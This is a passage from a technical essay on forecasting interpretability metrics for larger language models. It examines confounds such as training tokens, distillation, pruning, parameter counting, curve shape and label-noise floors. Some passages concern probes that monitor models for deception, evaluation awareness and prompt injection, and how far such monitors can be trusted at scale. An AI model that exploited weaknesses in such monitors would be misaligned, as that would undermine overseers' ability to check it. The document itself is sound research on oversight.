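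A forecaster, unlike someone trying to explain the trend, doesn't need to know b. If the developer gives the next model a budget on the same trend, b + cγ is the right slope to use, and the fourth premise can be weakened to "the models differ in other ways, but those differences continue at the same rate". It is hard to believe that token budgets will keep growing at that rate. Gemma 3's trend implies about 140 trillion tokens for a one-trillion-parameter model, whereas *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, one of the larger published budgets. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma team trained small models on a larger model's outputs to simulate training beyond the number of available tokens.

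### Token budgets, family by family

Developers have followed different rules for how training data changes with model size. All eight Pythia sizes were trained on the same text in the same order (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). Meta trained Llama 3 on a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, with the 405B model only slightly higher at 15.6 trillion (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Google trained larger models on more tokens in both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

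| Family | Sizes | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter, smallest to largest | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 0.3 trillion at every size | 4,300 to 25 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | about 15 trillion | 1,900 to 39 | about 0 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 2, 8 and 13 trillion | 1,000 to 480 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion | 2,000 to 520 | 0.64 |

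Gemma 3 carries more than half the weight in Chaudhary and colleagues' pooled evaluation-awareness fit, so much of that trend comes from a family whose training tokens rise sevenfold with size. Pooling families can make the overlap between size and tokens worse. Qwen3 8B is 8 times the size of the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 1B, which trained on 4 trillion tokens, and it trained on 9 times as many.

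Using Pythia removes the bias, because with γ = 0 the fitted slope is b. That slope describes models trained on 300 billion tokens, so a projection to a modern model still needs c, which cannot be estimated from the final Pythia models because they all trained on the same number of tokens. With the invented c of 0.030, a target trained on 15 trillion tokens would score 0.051 above the Pythia line.

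Fixing the tokens also changes something else. Pythia-70M received about 4,300 tokens per parameter and Pythia-12B about 25. The *Gemma 2* report treats 500 billion tokens as ten times the compute-optimal amount for a 2B model (the amount that gives the lowest loss for a given computing budget), which works out at 25 per parameter. By that measure Pythia-12B had about the right amount of text and Pythia-70M about 170 times too much. If what matters for a metric is tokens per parameter, with b′ as the effect of size at a constant ratio, then

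y = a + b′ · log N + c · log(T/N) = a + (b′ − c) · log N + c · log T.

The Pythia slope is therefore b′ − c. If c is 0.030, a Pythia slope of 0.020 and a constant-ratio slope of 0.050 describe the same models, so the effect of size has a single value only once the researcher states what is held fixed.

Measuring a metric at the end of training compares Pythia models at different stages of development, even though they all trained on the same number of tokens. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) examines the published loss curves. After smoothing, Pythia-70M's training loss reached its minimum at about 106 billion tokens and then rose. Pythia-160M reached its minimum at about 160 billion, while the loss of Pythia-410M was still falling near the end of the run. There is only one run per size, so the exact positions may be partly due to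 chance, but the smallest model spent almost two thirds of its training past its lowest loss.

Tokens and size can also interact, which the additive formula does not allow. Biderman and colleagues tested models on multiplication and recorded how much better they did on problems whose numbers are common in the training text than on problems with rare ones. With four worked examples in the prompt, the gap in accuracy was:

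| Tokens seen | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 7.8 points | 12.6 points | 13.2 points |
| 300 billion | 12.8 points | 66.0 points | 75.6 points |

The 12B model's gap is 5 points larger than the 1B model's early in training and 63 points larger at the end. Fitting this pattern requires another term, d · log N · log T, which makes the slope on log N equal to b + d · log T. A size trend measured at 300 billion tokens could then have the wrong slope for models trained on 15 trillion, as well as the wrong level. The gap measures behaviour, however, and internal metrics may depend on tokens in a simpler way.

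Some metrics hardly depend on the number of training tokens once training is well under way. Pythia's name-copying heads, for example, appear early in training at every size, so in a family trained on trillions of tokens, the token budget should have little effect on whether they exist. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Tigges and colleagues found that the measured strength of these heads eventually declined during training, while the models continued to perform the task that depends on them. The effect of training tokens, c, is negative for such a metric. If the larger models in a family were trained on more tokens, successor heads would appear to weaken with size even if size had no effect.

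### Small models made from large ones

In ordinary pretraining, the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. In distillation, a larger model (the teacher) supplies a probability for every possible next token, and the smaller model (the student) learns to match them. The loss for one position is

−Σ P_teacher(x) · log P_student(x),

summed over the possible tokens x. Suppose that the teacher gives "mat" 0.5, "sofa" 0.3 and "floor" 0.2, while the student gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Ordinary training on a text that continues with "mat" pushes the student's 0.6 towards 1. Distillation pushes "mat" down to 0.5 and "sofa" up to 0.3, so the student also learns which other words would have been reasonable. For Gemma 3, Google saved computation by sampling 256 tokens at each position according to the teacher's probabilities and ignoring the rest.

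Pruning makes a small model out of a large one by deleting parts of it, usually followed by distillation to repair the damage. Several families that interpretability researchers use for size trends include models made in one or both ways:

| Family | Trained with a teacher | Trained without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B and 9B, distilled | 27B |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, distilled | none |
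| Llama 3.2 | 1B and 3B, pruned and then distilled | none |
| Ministral 3 | 14B, 8B and 3B, pruned and distilled in sequence | none |

The teachers for Llama 3.2 were the 8B and 70B models of Llama 3.1, according to NVIDIA's *Model Information*, a page that reproduces Meta's description of the models. Fitting one line to Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B and Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B would combine two pruned students with their teachers. The students were also trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the teachers.

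Gemma 2 is the more treacherous case, because the method changes at the top of the range. The Gemma team measured what distillation is worth at three small sizes, with a 7B teacher. Their scores are perplexities, so lower is better:

| | 200M | 400M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 23 | 19 | 17 |
| Distilled | 21 | 17 | 15 |

A distilled 400M model predicts text as well as a 1B model trained from scratch, so distillation had the same effect as making the model 2.5 times larger. A series that changes method the way Gemma 2 does, with the two smaller models distilled and the largest trained from scratch, has perplexities of 21, 17 and 17, so the improvement appears to stop at 400M. Loss (the logarithm of perplexity) falls by about 0.43 for each tenfold increase in size in the from-scratch series and 0.47 in the distilled series, but by only 0.29 in the mixed series. These slopes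 are rough because the perplexities are rounded to whole numbers.

Manek's evaluation awareness scores fall with size across three Gemma 2 models. Google trained the two smaller models by distillation and the 27B model without it. Distillation may have nothing to do with the decline, but the three scores aren't enough to rule it out.

The Gemma team compared distillation with training from scratch only on perplexity and benchmarks. A 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks from scratch and 67.7 with distillation. The effect on internals is uncertain. A student might form cleaner representations because its training signal carries more information per token, or it might match the teacher's outputs while organising its activations quite differently. A direct test would run the same probes and circuit searches on two models of the same size, one distilled and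 one not. Without that test, nobody can correct a size trend in interpretability metrics for distillation, because a correction based on perplexity may not apply to probe results.

#### What pruning does to the series

Two pruned models with the same parameter count can have different shapes. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes two 4B models that NVIDIA made from Llama 3.1 8B. The first has all 32 of the original layers, but its activation vector was cut from 4,096 entries to 3,072. The second has the full vector but 16 fewer layers. A linear probe therefore has 3,072 weights on the first model and 4,096 on the second. A search for the best layer has 32 candidates on the first and 16 on the second, and a circuit search on the second covers far fewer connections. These differences all affect interpretability metrics, but a plot of those metrics against parameter count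 shows the two models as the same size.

Token counts also stop being comparable when a model is pruned from a larger one. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes an 8B model made from a 15B one with 40 times fewer tokens than the team's earlier 8B model had needed. With c at 0.030, the formula above would lower the expected score by 0.048 for that reduction in tokens, but the pruned model starts with weights that the parent learned from its own training data.

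Ministral 3 is the most extreme case of this mixing. Mistral started from a larger existing model, Mistral Small 3.1, pruned it to 14B and distilled it, then repeated both steps on the result to reach 8B, and again to reach 3B (*Ministral 3*, 2026). Mistral Small 3.1 was the teacher each time. The whole sequence makes one pass through the training data, so each size trains on a different part of it. Counting all the training behind its weights, the 3B model has had the most of the three, which is the reverse of Gemma.

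A trend across such a series describes how readability changes as engineers cut down one model. Extrapolating it upwards means applying it to a model that someone trains at a larger size, which is a different process. Smaller models that inherit their parent's representations could well score alike, which might be one reason probe error falls less with size in Ministral-3 than in the other four families that Wu and Wei probed.

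Pruned models don't keep all of their parent's abilities either. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested the 4B model with half its layers removed, after distillation on about 94 billion tokens. The pruned model solved 23.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, or 49% of the original model's score. On a programming benchmark it reached 34% of the original's score. This is not a controlled comparison, according to the paper, and later rounds of specialised training reportedly improve the results. In an interpretability study, a model like this resembles Pythia-70M on the copying task, because it is a small model at the end of the range and may be failing at the behaviour under study.

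### Data mixture and recipe

Developers have to change other settings with size. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, usually has to be lower in larger models. In Pythia it peaks at 0.001 for the 70M model and at 0.00012 for the 12B model. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) lists peaks of 0.0003, 0.00015 and 0.00008 for Llama 3 at 8B, 70B and 405B. Using one rate for all sizes would train some of the models badly, so the measured effect of size always includes the effect of adjusting the learning rate. This does little harm to a projection to a larger model, because its developer will lower the rate as well.

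Accidental differences are worse because there is no reason for them to continue at larger sizes. In the first release of Pythia, the learning rate decayed to zero for the 6.9B and 12B models but to a tenth of its peak for the smaller ones. Three of the smaller models also trained with twice the batch size of all the other models. Biderman and colleagues did not expect either difference to matter much, but they retrained the whole family and repeated their analyses. Few commercial developers would pay to do that for a clean comparison.

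Even the second release has an odd member. Wang and colleagues, in the study of weight changes, left Pythia-1B out of every comparison across sizes, for three reasons:

- It is the only size whose developers trained it in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a wider range and fewer digits than the fp16 format used for the others. They switched after the loss spiked late in the run.
- It has 16 layers, while the next smaller and next larger models both have 24, so depth doesn't rise steadily with size.
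- One of its released checkpoints, at step 116,000, has the wrong contents and seems to come from a different run.

They did not measure how much the number format affects their results, but they consider the format alone enough to justify the exclusion. The same shape set the 1B model apart in Makou and colleagues' circuit searches. Excluding it from that study for its recipe, and the 70M model for failing the task, would leave only three sizes to extrapolate from.

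Differences in training data are harder to see. About 50% of Llama 3's corpus is general text, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Gemma 2 was trained mainly on English, and Gemma 3 added other languages and images. Gemma 3's 1B model has no image encoder, and its context length (the amount of text it can process at once) is a quarter of the other sizes'. The larger models' token budgets include images and the 1B model's presumably does not, so the smallest model probably differs from the others in the kind of training data as well as the amount.

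Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, give some idea of how much this can matter. They fitted power laws of loss against size for three families on three kinds of text. The table gives the R² of each fit:

| Test text | Qwen | Pythia | GPT-2 | All models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| C4 (general web text) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
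| GitHub (code) | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

Size predicts loss on web text well within every model family, but it predicts almost nothing about loss on code for GPT-2, an early OpenAI family that predates heavy training on code. Even for loss, the metric with the best record of extrapolation, the quality of the trend depends on how well the training data match the test. A probe for deception or for knowledge of chemistry is also a test on a particular kind of text, so a developer who adds more of that text to the next model's training data can change the score without changing the model's size.

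Post-training adds differences between models that their pretraining budgets don't reflect. Google made each released Gemma 2 chat model by averaging the weights of several models from instruction-tuning runs with different settings. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models learned partly from a large instruction-tuned teacher. These differences can have a large effect on a trend, as the Llama 3.2 scores of Nayan and colleagues showed. Fitting only base models avoids this, but most of the models people want forecasts for are assistants.

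### Where the target sits on the size axis

Even with a sound fitted line, a projection needs the size of the larger model, and parameters can be counted in more than one way. Most of Pythia-70M's parameters are embeddings, the tables that convert between tokens and activation vectors, and only 18.9 million are elsewhere. Biderman and colleagues recommend using the non-embedding count as the measure of size for most analyses. By that count, the largest Pythia model is 600 times the size of the smallest, rather than 170 times. If a metric rises by 0.10 from the smallest model to the largest, the slope per tenfold increase in size is 0.045 using all parameters and 0.036 using non-embedding parameters. The projected gains from 12B to one trillion parameters are then 0.086 and 0.070, respectively. Until January 2023 the models were named by their non-embedding counts, so the "Pythia-19M" in an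 early analysis is the model now called Pythia-70M.

Gemma 2's smallest model has 2.6 billion parameters in total and 2.0 billion without embeddings. Using total parameter counts for all three sizes, instead of the sizes in the model names, raises the family's γ from 0.73 to 0.81, which also changes the size of the token bias.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design. Some layers contain many parallel sub-networks (experts), and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters that one token uses. The leaderboard reprinted in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones.

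Wu and Wei's truth-probe law, E = 0.15 · N^(−0.22), gives an error of 0.036 for DeepSeek-V3 at its total size and 0.068 at its active size. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it gives 0.026 and 0.054. That difference is almost as wide as the 95% interval that the same law gives for a 720B model. The choice of size also changes how far the law is extrapolated. Kimi's active size of 104 billion parameters is 1.4 times the size of the largest model in the fit, while its total size of 2.8 trillion is 39 times.

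Facts learned in training may be spread over all the experts, which is a reason to use the total parameter count. However, the activations that a probe reads for one token come only from the experts that processed it, which is a reason to use the active count. The Gemma team compares models by total parameters because memory limits what people can run. Wu and Wei probed only dense models, so their data cannot show which count to use.

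Researchers could settle part of the question by probing an open mixture-of-experts model and calculating what size of dense model would have the same error. If the measured error were 0.045, the law gives (0.15/0.045)^(1/0.22), or about 240 billion parameters. This estimate would be rough, because solving for size magnifies errors when the exponent is small. A probe error 10% higher or lower, which is an ordinary deviation from the line, changes the implied size by a factor of about 1.5.

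#### Models of undisclosed size

The size of a closed model is often a guess. The March 2025 leaderboard in the Gemma 3 report gives sizes for only three of its top 21 models: Gemma 3 27B and two DeepSeek models with 671 billion parameters. The sizes of Google's own Gemini models are left blank, although Google wrote the report. If an outside researcher believes that a closed model has between 300 billion and 3 trillion parameters, the truth-probe law gives an error from 0.043 down to 0.026, before allowing for scatter around the line. A developer that withholds the size is unlikely to publish the training token budget or the distillation teacher, so the researcher probably can't correct for those either.

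### Designs that separate the factors, and their cost

The most informative design trains every combination of several sizes and several token budgets, so that size and tokens are uncorrelated across the sample. At least one series of models varies the two separately, and it belongs with the tests of projections against larger models. Training one Pythia model of each of the eight sizes took 136,070 A100 GPU-hours, including 72,300 for the 12B model. The six sizes up to 2.8B took about 30,300. Training each of those six on 30, 95 and 300 billion tokens would take roughly 43,000 GPU-hours, since training time grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

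Biderman and colleagues also estimated that 25 repeated runs with different random seeds would cost about $10 million, which they called "ruinously expensive". If that estimate covers the whole family of models, it implies a price of about $3 per A100-hour, which would put the grid of 18 models at about $125,000. Academic groups could share that cost, but the largest model in the grid would have only 2.8 billion parameters.

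Researchers can instead use saved checkpoints, such as Pythia's, to measure a metric at many token counts without training anything. However, a checkpoint at 100 billion tokens differs from a model trained with a 100-billion-token budget, because Pythia's learning rate falls along a single curve that spans the whole run. A third of the way through, the rate is still at about 78% of its peak, while a model meant to stop there would have come down to 10%. Checkpoints can therefore show whether a metric depends on tokens at all, but they give only an approximate c.

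To study the effect of training data, researchers can retrain only the end of a run. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training from saved checkpoints with most pronouns changed to feminine forms, which reduced the models' measured gender bias. Repeating the last 7% of the 1.4B run would take about 500 A100-hours. The team also trained the entire family a second time on a copy of the data with near-duplicates removed, which gives eight matched pairs that differ in one property of the text. Measuring an internal metric on both members of each pair would show whether deduplication changes the metric's slope against model size.

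Measuring the effect of distillation also requires matched pairs of models, one distilled and one trained from scratch at each size. Training the 160M, 410M and 1B sizes once each from scratch took about 8,400 hours, so adding the distilled models would bring the total to about 16,800, plus the compute to run the teacher over all the text. A team that already has such pairs, as the Gemma team did for its perplexity comparison, would only need to run the probes.

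Researchers without a training budget can choose existing models more carefully. Gemma 3 is better than Gemma 2 for estimating a size trend because all of its sizes use distillation, although its training tokens still increase with size. Llama 3.1 has nearly constant training tokens from 8B to 405B, but only three sizes. Adding log T, the log of training tokens, to the regression takes almost no compute, but it uses up one of the few degrees of freedom and can't separate the effects of size and tokens within a family such as Gemma 3.

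None of the affordable designs uses nearly as many training tokens as current models do. Training just the 12B Pythia model on 15 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion would take 3.6 million A100-hours, or about $11 million at the same hourly price.

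## The shape of the curve beyond the largest model

The truth-probe law of Wu and Wei is based on models with at most 72 billion parameters. Using it to forecast a one-trillion-parameter model assumes that the curve keeps its shape over a further factor of 14 in size, where nobody has measured it. This fifth premise is the hardest to check from small models, because several formulas can fit the same few points closely and then diverge at larger sizes.

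### Five curves through the same seven models

Wu and Wei plot the errors (1 − AUROC) of their truth probes on seven sizes of Qwen2.5 but give numbers for only two, 0.18 at 0.5B and 0.056 at 72B. All seven errors are within 0.012 of the power law they fit, so the law's values at those sizes can approximate the measurements.

The table compares the law with four other formulas, whose constants keep them close to it. E is the probe error and N is the number of parameters in billions. The logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off here at AUROCs of 0.5 and 1. A floor is a level that the error approaches but never goes below.

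| Curve | Formula for E | 0.5B | 72B | 1T | 10T | Size at which E reaches 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log size | 0.149 − 0.053·log₁₀N | 0.165 | 0.051 | −0.010 | −0.063 | 270B |
| Power law | 0.15·N^(−0.22) | 0.175 | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 9,500B |
| Logistic | 0.5 / (1 + 2.34·N^0.28) | 0.171 | 0.057 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 4,100B |
| Power law with a floor | 0.03 + 0.122·N^(−0.32) | 0.182 | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0.036 | never |
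| Curve that turns | 0.152·N^(−0.29 + 0.02·ln N) | 0.188 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.057 | never |

At all seven sizes, every formula is within 0.013 of the power law, about as far as the worst-fitting model is from it. Beyond 72B, the formulas disagree about what matters most to a safety team: how large a model must be to reach the error the team needs. For an error of 0.02, one formula gives 270B, another gives 9,500B, and a third never gets that low, because its error stops falling near 1,400B and then rises.

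The curve with a floor differs from the plain power law by at most 4% at any of the seven sizes, while the measured errors typically scatter around the power law by about 11%. Telling the two curves apart at the usual 95% level would therefore take roughly ten times as many models between 0.5B and 72B. One measurement at one trillion parameters would help more, because the curves are 32% apart there.

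The prediction interval doesn't cover the risk that the curve has a different shape beyond the largest model. At 10 trillion parameters, the plain power law has a 95% interval of 0.011 to 0.034, which excludes the 0.036 that the curve with a floor gives.

### Bounded metrics need a transform

The straight line in the table reaches zero error at about 650B and, having no limit, goes on to an impossible AUROC above 1.

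The bound also distorts the curve inside the measured range. Under the power law, the AUROC at 1B, 10B, 100B and 1T is 0.850, 0.910, 0.946 and 0.967. The error falls by 40% with each tenfold increase in size, but the AUROC gains shrink from about 6 points to 4 and then 2, so the probe seems to be running out of improvement. Wu and Wei plot and fit the error for this reason. Their seven points bend towards 1 when plotted as AUROC, but fall along a straight line when plotted as error on a logarithmic scale.

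Taking the logarithm of the error protects only one end of the scale, since a straight line in log E can never reach a perfect score but can go past chance. Carried downwards, the truth-probe law passes an error of 0.5 at about 4 million parameters. A logit transform protects both ends. For a metric y with lower limit L and upper limit U it is

z = ln((y − L) / (U − y)),

and a straight line in z against log size is a logistic curve in y. With L = 0.5 and U = 1 it gives the logistic row of the table.

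The two transforms forecast errors of 0.033 and 0.029 at one trillion parameters. These forecasts are close because both transforms let the error shrink towards zero. The choice between them matters less than whether the error levels off above zero.

A transform also changes which models count most in the fit. A miss of 0.01 in AUROC is 6% of the smallest model's error and 18% of the largest model's, so least squares on log E gives the large models much more weight. That suits a forecast, provided the test set is big enough to measure the large models' errors well.

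The log transform is harder to apply to circuit faithfulness because some circuits score above 100%, so their shortfall from 100% is negative and has no logarithm. Dropping those circuits to make the transform work removes the highest scores from the trend.

### Has the error a floor?

Wu and Wei looked for floors by fitting two competing formulas to each task's 70 measurements, which cover seven Qwen2.5 sizes and ten label counts. The first is the sum of a floor, a power law in model size and a power law in the number of labels, the same form Hoffmann and colleagues used for pretraining loss. The second adds a floor to Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula for size and data.

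The fitted floor was zero on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, judging whether a text breaks a content rule, it was 0.002 under the additive formula. When the formulas were refitted to resampled measurements, both ends of the 90% interval for the floor were zero in nine of the twelve combinations of task and formula.

This is good evidence that probe error is not levelling off between 0.5B and 72B. A floor just below the 72B model's error would have visibly flattened the right-hand end of the curve.

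The evidence about smaller floors is weaker. Resampling reuses the same seven models, so the intervals include no information from larger ones. An interval from zero to zero means that nearly every refit put the floor at zero, the lowest value it can take. This can happen when a formula has the wrong shape elsewhere and the floor term compensates. Such a mismatch is plausible, because both formulas were worse than Wu and Wei's own laws at predicting whether more labels or a larger model was the cheaper way to reach a target (right in 17 and 20 of 45 cases, against 33 for the laws).

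The three wider intervals also matter for forecasts. On prompt injection, where the probe looks for harmful instructions hidden in data, the joint formula's interval for the floor extends to 0.033. The plain power law for that task, 0.093·N^(−0.189), gives 0.025 at one trillion parameters. The measurements allow a floor above that value, which would make the forecast impossible.

Xiaohua Zhai and colleagues, whom Wu and Wei cite, also found a floor for probes on image models. They fitted the error of linear probes trained on ten labelled examples per class to a power law in training computation plus a constant that more computation does not remove. It is similarly unclear whether pretraining loss has a floor, since Hoffmann and colleagues' law includes one and Kaplan and colleagues' original law does not.

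### Two orders of magnitude on both axes

Researchers have reported power laws for many things, including protein networks and the internet, and most of those laws failed careful statistical tests. As a rule of thumb, the data for a candidate power law should fall roughly on a straight line on logarithmic axes over at least two orders of magnitude in both quantities. The relation between body size and metabolic rate passes easily, because it holds from bacteria to whales.

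The Qwen2.5 truth probes pass only on model size, which spans a factor of 144, or a little over two orders of magnitude. Their errors span a factor of 3.2, or about half an order of magnitude.

No realistic set of models could fix this. With an exponent of 0.22, the error falls a hundredfold only if model size grows by a factor of 10^(2/0.22), or more than a billion. The steepest exponent Wu and Wei found for this type of probe in any task and family was 0.63, which would still require a factor of about 1,500.

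Bounded metrics generally have trouble spanning the two orders of magnitude that the rule requires on each axis. An AUROC can only double between chance and perfection. Its error can vary more, but it starts at 0.5 at most, so spanning two orders of magnitude requires measuring an error of 0.005 or less. With 400 test prompts, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.995 is about 0.0035, or 70% of the error being measured. The share of connections that a circuit search keeps is also bounded. In the Pythia searches of Makou and colleagues, it fell by a factor of 11 while model size rose by a factor of 20, so neither axis spans two orders of magnitude. Feature counts have no upper limit and could meet the rule, but a count that follows the SAE's dictionary size would do so only because the dictionary grew.

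A formula can fail the rule and still be useful. The scaling laws for pretraining loss fail it, yet they have predicted the loss of larger models well. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for model size was about 0.076, so a ten-thousandfold increase in parameters roughly halves the loss. Under the rule, a good straight-line fit over half an order of magnitude is not proof of a power law. The five formulas in the table also stay close together over that range.

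The slope is also hard to estimate locally. When Wu and Wei fitted their law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, the exponent ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. Variation that large would hide a gentle bend in the true curve.

### Trends that reverse

In the best-documented reversals, larger language models first got worse at a task and then better. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, asked for tasks on which performance falls as models grow. It tested submissions on models of up to 280B parameters and gave awards to eleven tasks. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested all eleven on four sizes of Google's PaLM, from 1B to 540B. As model size increased, performance kept falling on four tasks, rose on one, and fell and then rose on the other six.

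The largest PaLM is less than twice the size of the largest model in the contest, although training it took about five times as much computation as training any contest model. Extending the contest's downward curves to 540B parameters would have predicted the wrong direction on more than half the tasks.

Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain a distractor, a second task that interferes with the real one. One contest task tells the model to treat a sum as text and then asks for the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9, but a model that does the addition gets 1,107 and answers 1. A small model can neither add nor follow the instruction, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can add, so it does worse than guessing, and a large enough model may follow the instruction. Wei and colleagues call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it. PaLM was still getting worse on this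 task at 540B parameters.

The shape also depended on the prompt. With one worked example before each question, the curves for all four tasks where performance had kept getting worse became U-shaped or flat. The same models can therefore produce two different curves, and a projection from one would not predict the other.

Performance can also improve with size and then get worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest's own report, describes this pattern on a test of whether models resist instructions planted in their input. The report also questions OpenAI's claim of a U-shaped curve on another contest task, because the claim relied on GPT-4, which may not belong to the same series as the earlier models.

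All of these tasks measure behaviour, and probe scores need not follow the same pattern. But distractors can affect probes too. If medium-sized models represent the layout of a test prompt much more strongly than its purpose, a probe for evaluation awareness may learn to detect layout at those sizes, and its score would dip on prompts with a different layout.

#### The valley of confused abstractions

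A conjecture about interpretability has the same shape. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described the views of Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, but stressed that the post was his own interpretation. In the post's diagram, simple models are easy to understand, somewhat stronger ones are harder because their concepts are muddled, and still stronger ones become easier again as their concepts get crisper. The dip in interpretability became known as the valley of confused abstractions.

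Olah's examples come from image recognition. A handwritten-digit classifier with no hidden layer is easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer is very hard. AlexNet, a much larger network for classifying photographs, is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. Olah calls these observations qualitative and unsystematic, and says the idea is vague and may not be true.

Whether the valley exists in language models is disputed. In an exchange quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubts it because single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, unlike what happens with images. The other participant replies that this could be the near side of the valley. So if interpretability falls from 1B to 30B parameters, the trend could be a steady decline or the first half of a dip, and the two imply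 opposite things about a much larger model.

#### Nine vision networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used human judges to test whether interpretability improves with scale. They compared nine image networks, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. For 84 randomly chosen units in each network, they showed people images that activate the unit strongly and images that barely activate it. People then picked which of two new images they thought would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people.

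People were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks when the examples were natural photographs. Units did not become easier to understand in larger networks or with larger training sets, which ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. The newest designs did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

The score depended heavily on how difficult the question was. At first, the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole image set. When the researchers instead chose images with slightly less extreme activations, accuracy dropped sharply in both networks they retested, and it fell almost to chance when the example images were computer-generated.

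The study is dated, covering single units in nine image networks that are tiny by current standards. The networks differ in design as well as size, so the study cannot isolate an effect of scale. The researchers could not test the largest vision model of the time, which has 22 billion parameters, because its developers had not released it. The researchers still thought it unlikely that more models would change the picture drastically. However, their networks span a factor of 13 in size, and the untested model is about 250 times larger than the largest of them. A valley of the kind Olah describes could fit inside that gap.

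### Jumps and the choice of metric

Some curves seem to stay flat and then jump. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the choice of metric can determine whether a trend looks smooth or abrupt, and Wu and Wei apply this argument to AUROC.

Suppose a circuit has ten connections, and a search finds each one independently with a probability of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 in four models of increasing size. The expected share of connections found rises in a straight line, but the probability of recovering the whole circuit is 0.11, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60. A line fitted to the second set of scores is too low for the next model, and someone with only the two smallest models would see almost no sign of the steeper rise that follows. Any metric with a pass mark, such as the share of circuits above 80% faithfulness, has the same effect.

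A practical check is to fit the same formula to a second metric. Safety teams often care about the miss rate, the share of harmful items a probe fails to flag when it may raise a false alarm on only 1% of harmless ones. Wu and Wei refitted their laws to this rate on four tasks. The typical misfit for their main type of probe was 0.022 to 0.058, compared with 0.024 to 0.036 for probe error on the same measurements. Their formula is therefore not specific to AUROC, though it fits some tasks less well at a strict threshold.

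The metric argument explains jumps better than it explains reversals. Rescaling a score can stretch or compress a rising curve, but it cannot make the curve fall if it preserves the order of the scores. A U-shape in one consistent score needs a different explanation, such as a distractor.

### Reasons beyond fit

If seven points are too few to choose between formulas, an argument about mechanism might give a reason to prefer one. Wu and Wei choose their power law because it fits and forecasts well, but they propose no mechanism for it.

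One candidate for the curve is a power law without a floor. Suppose the k-th most common fact in the training text has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), with a > 0, and that a model with N parameters learns the K most common facts, where K is proportional to N. The facts it has not learned then make up a share of all mentions proportional to the sum of k^(−(1+a)) over k > K, which is roughly proportional to K^(−a). If probe error is proportional to that share, it falls as N^(−a).

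The argument works only if the test contains facts in the same proportions as the training text. Wu and Wei spread their subjects over ten bands of fame so that famous ones would not dominate. If the test samples M facts evenly, the share that the model lacks is 1 − K/M, which falls linearly in N and reaches zero at a finite size. They also test each probe on kinds of fact that were absent from its training, so some of the error may come from poor transfer rather than missing knowledge. A power law on this test needs some other explanation. The exponent also varies between families, from 0.10 for Ministral-3 to 0.41 for Qwen3.5 on the same task, and a good theory would explain why.

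The case for a floor is more concrete. Suppose a probe is perfect, but a share ε of the test labels in each class is wrong. Take a random item labelled positive and a random item labelled negative:

- Both labels are right with probability (1 − ε)², and the probe ranks the pair correctly.
- Exactly one is wrong with probability 2ε(1 − ε). The two items are then really of the same kind, and the order is a coin toss.
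- Both are wrong with probability ε², and the probe's correct ranking counts as a mistake.

If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, a perfect probe has an AUROC of (1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε) = 1 − ε. Its error is therefore ε, and a larger model won't lower it. With 3% of labels wrong, the minimum error is 0.03, as shown in the table.

Wu and Wei suspect that the content-rule task has the noisiest labels of their six, because those labels mix human votes, listed categories and judgments by language models. It also has some of the flattest trends, with exponents of 0.04 to 0.08 in three of the families, as expected of a curve near its floor. Even the truth task may have a few bad labels, because it includes statements about which language a person speaks, and some people speak two.

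Researchers can measure this kind of floor without a larger model. If 3% of the labels are wrong, checking 1,000 of them by hand would give the error rate to within about one percentage point.

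## Projections checked against larger models

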